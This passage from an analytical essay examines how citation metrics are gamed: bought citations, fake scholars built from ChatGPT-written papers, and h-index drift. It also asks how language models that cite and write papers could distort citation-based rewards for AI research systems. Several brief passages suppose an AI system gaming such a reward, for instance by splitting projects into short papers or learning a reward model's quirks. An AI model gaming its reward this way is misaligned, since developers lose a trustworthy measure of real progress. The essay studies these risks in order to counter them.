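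Ibrahim and colleagues then invented a scholar at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news, which cited only the scholar's own work, and uploaded them to three preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the scholar with 380 citations. The team then bought 50 more from a company that one of the suspicious authors seemed to have used. These came from five papers, four of them in one journal that mainly publishes chemistry.

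As early as 2012, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* described how a few fake documents on a university website raised one real researcher's citation count from 862 to 1,297.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose detecting bulk citation purchases with the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% had an index of 12 or less, while the five suspicious authors had between 23 and 45. A scientist can have a high index without buying citations, since other papers may often cite several of a pioneer's papers at once. The index also misses small purchases, because fifty citations from five papers can't by themselves produce an index above 5.

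### More authors and shorter papers

Honest drift shows up as slow changes across the whole literature. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for them in more than 120 million papers. The last column gives each feature's rank correlation with citations after five years:

| Feature | Earlier average | Average in 2014 | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
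| Authors | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 | 0.22 |
| Words in the title | 8.7 (1900) | 11.8 | 0.10 |
| Words in the abstract | 116 (1970) | 180 | 0.26 |
| Pages | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 | 0.13 |

The share of papers with at least one self-citation rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014. Fire and Guestrin conclude that citation and publication counts have become targets and are losing their value.

Three of the four features changed in the direction associated with more citations, but papers got shorter, which is associated with fewer. Shorter papers make more sense if researchers were trying to publish more of them. Researchers who started their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

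These trends are consistent with Goodhart's law but don't establish it. Research teams may have grown because the work needs more kinds of expertise, and authors who publish more have more of their own papers to cite. Most of the fall in page counts had happened by 1990, 15 years before the h-index was introduced, although universities were already counting publications.

An AI system could drift in the same way, but much faster. If a short paper earns almost as much reward as a long one, splitting every project into three short papers nearly triples the reward without any extra research.

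### The h-index and scientific awards

A scientist's h-index is the largest number n for which n of their papers have at least n citations each. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tested whether it still identifies the scientists whom their peers admire. The study compared rankings by h-index with rankings by awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies, for 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields.

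In Scopus data for physics, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. Across all four fields and two databases, it fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

Larger author teams are a better explanation than gaming. The highly cited physicists in the sample averaged 78 co-authors per paper in 1994 and 952 in 2019. Large physics collaborations list every member on every paper. If a collaboration with 3,000 members publishes 100 papers that each get 100 citations, all 3,000 have an h-index of at least 100.

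Koltun and Hafner tested this by dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index. This version, h-frac, had a correlation with awards of 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. The ordinary h-index's correlation with awards still declined when they left out researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so giant collaborations don't fully explain the decline. Smaller increases in team size could explain the rest.

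Some of that growth may be a response to metrics. In Fong and Wilhite's surveys, 35.5% of respondents had added an author who contributed little. But the most common reason was that the added author ran the laboratory, which has as much to do with power as with publication counts.

The sample may also exaggerate the decline. Koltun and Hafner chose people who were highly cited at the time of the study, so range restriction would be strongest in the latest years. They found the same pattern among the less cited half of each field, which makes range restriction less likely to explain the whole decline.

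### Language models as citers

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references from memory. About 43% of the suggestions matched real works. Of these, around 90% were among the most cited 10% for their field and year. Over 60% were among the most cited 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' actual reference lists.

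Famous works are presumably easier to remember correctly, so leaving out suggested references that didn't exist could create some of this bias. Algaba and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited references, and the gap remained. However, GPT-4o had no search tool, and the papers were journal articles from 1999 to 2021. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, found a similar tendency in GPT-4 with papers from leading AI conferences.

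The effect on the literature depends on how many references people let models choose. Suppose human authors give 28% of their references to the top 1% of papers and models give 60%. If models chose a quarter of the references, the top 1% would receive 36% of all references.

Authors don't always seem to check what models give them. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no references to non-existent works in the 2021 proceedings of four computer science conferences, but 38 in their 2025 proceedings. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same wrong title in 16 papers at three AI conferences and suggests that authors copied it from one another. They might instead have copied it from a common source or got it from the same model.

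Models also make it very easy to write papers whose only purpose is to be cited. If nine papers all cite one another, each has eight citations, enough to beat an uncited paper under the filter Tong and colleagues used for their training pairs.

Acceptance decisions can also be gamed. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that automated agents could flood a conference with plausible papers to exploit its acceptance rate. If a conference always accepts a quarter of submissions, 2,000 worthless extra papers would create 500 extra places, and most of them would go to genuine papers that might otherwise have been rejected. Submissions are already growing so fast, as STOC's committee describes, that such a flood could be hard to notice.

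### When the same models write and cite

Using AI to write papers and using it to choose references could reinforce each other. If a generator trained with a citation-based reward writes papers, other language models trained on the same citation record may be more likely to cite those papers. Those citations then become training labels for the next reward model.

A simple example shows when this would matter. Two kinds of paper are equally good, but human authors give the first kind 60% of their citations, a lead of 10 points over an even split. Models that learn from the record double whatever lead they find. If models choose a share s of all references, then

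next lead = (1 − s) × 10 + s × 2 × current lead

When models choose a fifth of references, the lead grows from 10 points to about 13 and stops. When they choose half, the lead grows by five points each round until the models cite only the first kind, which then receives 80% of all citations. The reward model would also seem to become more accurate, because the citing models would share its preferences.

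I made up the doubling, and nobody has measured the real figure. Researchers have observed only parts of the loop:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Developers train idea generators on predicted citations | Observed |
| Models asked for references favour highly cited work | Observed in experiments |
| Authors who use AI cite more famous work in real papers | Mixed evidence |
| Errors in references spread between papers | Repeated errors observed, cause uncertain |
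| AI-written papers can raise one another's counts | Observed in a deliberate test |
| AI-written surveys cite one another and crowd out better work | Conjecture |
| Citations chosen by models distort the next reward model | Conjecture |

*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) raises concerns about AI-generated surveys. Surveys attract citations partly because they are convenient. *PseudoBench* (2026) warns that worthless AI-written papers could feed back into automated research systems as cited evidence.

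### Which remedies would help

Excluding self-citations is easy and would have removed all 380 of the invented scholar's first citations, but none of the 50 that Ibrahim and colleagues bought. Manipulation can also change form. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) cites work by Heneberg on how journals can move from excessive self-citation to trading citations with each other. Algorithms such as CIDRE catch some of the groups that trade citations, but they were designed for journals. A company could run thousands of research agents under different names, so a filter would need data on who operated each agent.

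Counting only citers who have never worked with the author would discard little data, because Liu and colleagues found that few human citations stay within an author's own circle. Models cite that circle even less, so this filter would keep almost all the references they choose, even when many unconnected authors rely on the same model. To exclude those references, developers would need to know which ones a model chose, and authors rarely disclose this. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* found no paper that acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences it examined required authors to disclose AI use.

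Another option is to cap how many citations an author can receive from any one paper. With a cap of three, the 50 purchased citations would have counted for at most 15. Using only a selective database such as Scopus would also exclude many fake citations, but Scopus doesn't index arXiv, where much alignment research appears.

Fixed historical labels are the strongest protection against new manipulation. If a developer counts only citations made before 2023, nothing published later can change a label, which also breaks the feedback loop. The old counts would still include coerced citations and reflect outdated interests. More importantly, a generator can still learn the quirks of the reward model when the labels are frozen.

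Hiding a metric's formula probably does more to prevent gaming by people than by AI systems, because a system in training receives thousands of scores and can learn what raises them without seeing the formula. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent gaming by people either, since promotion raises Altmetric scores even though some of the weights are private. Changing the metric regularly would help only if the new one had different weaknesses. It makes more sense to keep one measure out of training and use it to check whether the system is really improving.

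Of these remedies, only expert audits deal directly with both faking and honest drift. Many of the purchased citations would have been obvious to anyone who opened the citing papers. If 5% of a system's highest-scoring papers relied on a trick that experts could recognise, a random sample of 60 of the highest-scoring papers would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

To detect drift, experts could periodically rate a fresh sample of papers without seeing the rewards. The developer could then compare the ratings with the rewards, much as Koltun and Hafner compared the h-index with awards over time, and stop training if the correlation fell. Detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 325 rated papers at each of two checks. A large developer could afford this, but experts can only find mistakes they are able to recognise, which is a serious limit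 in conceptual alignment research.
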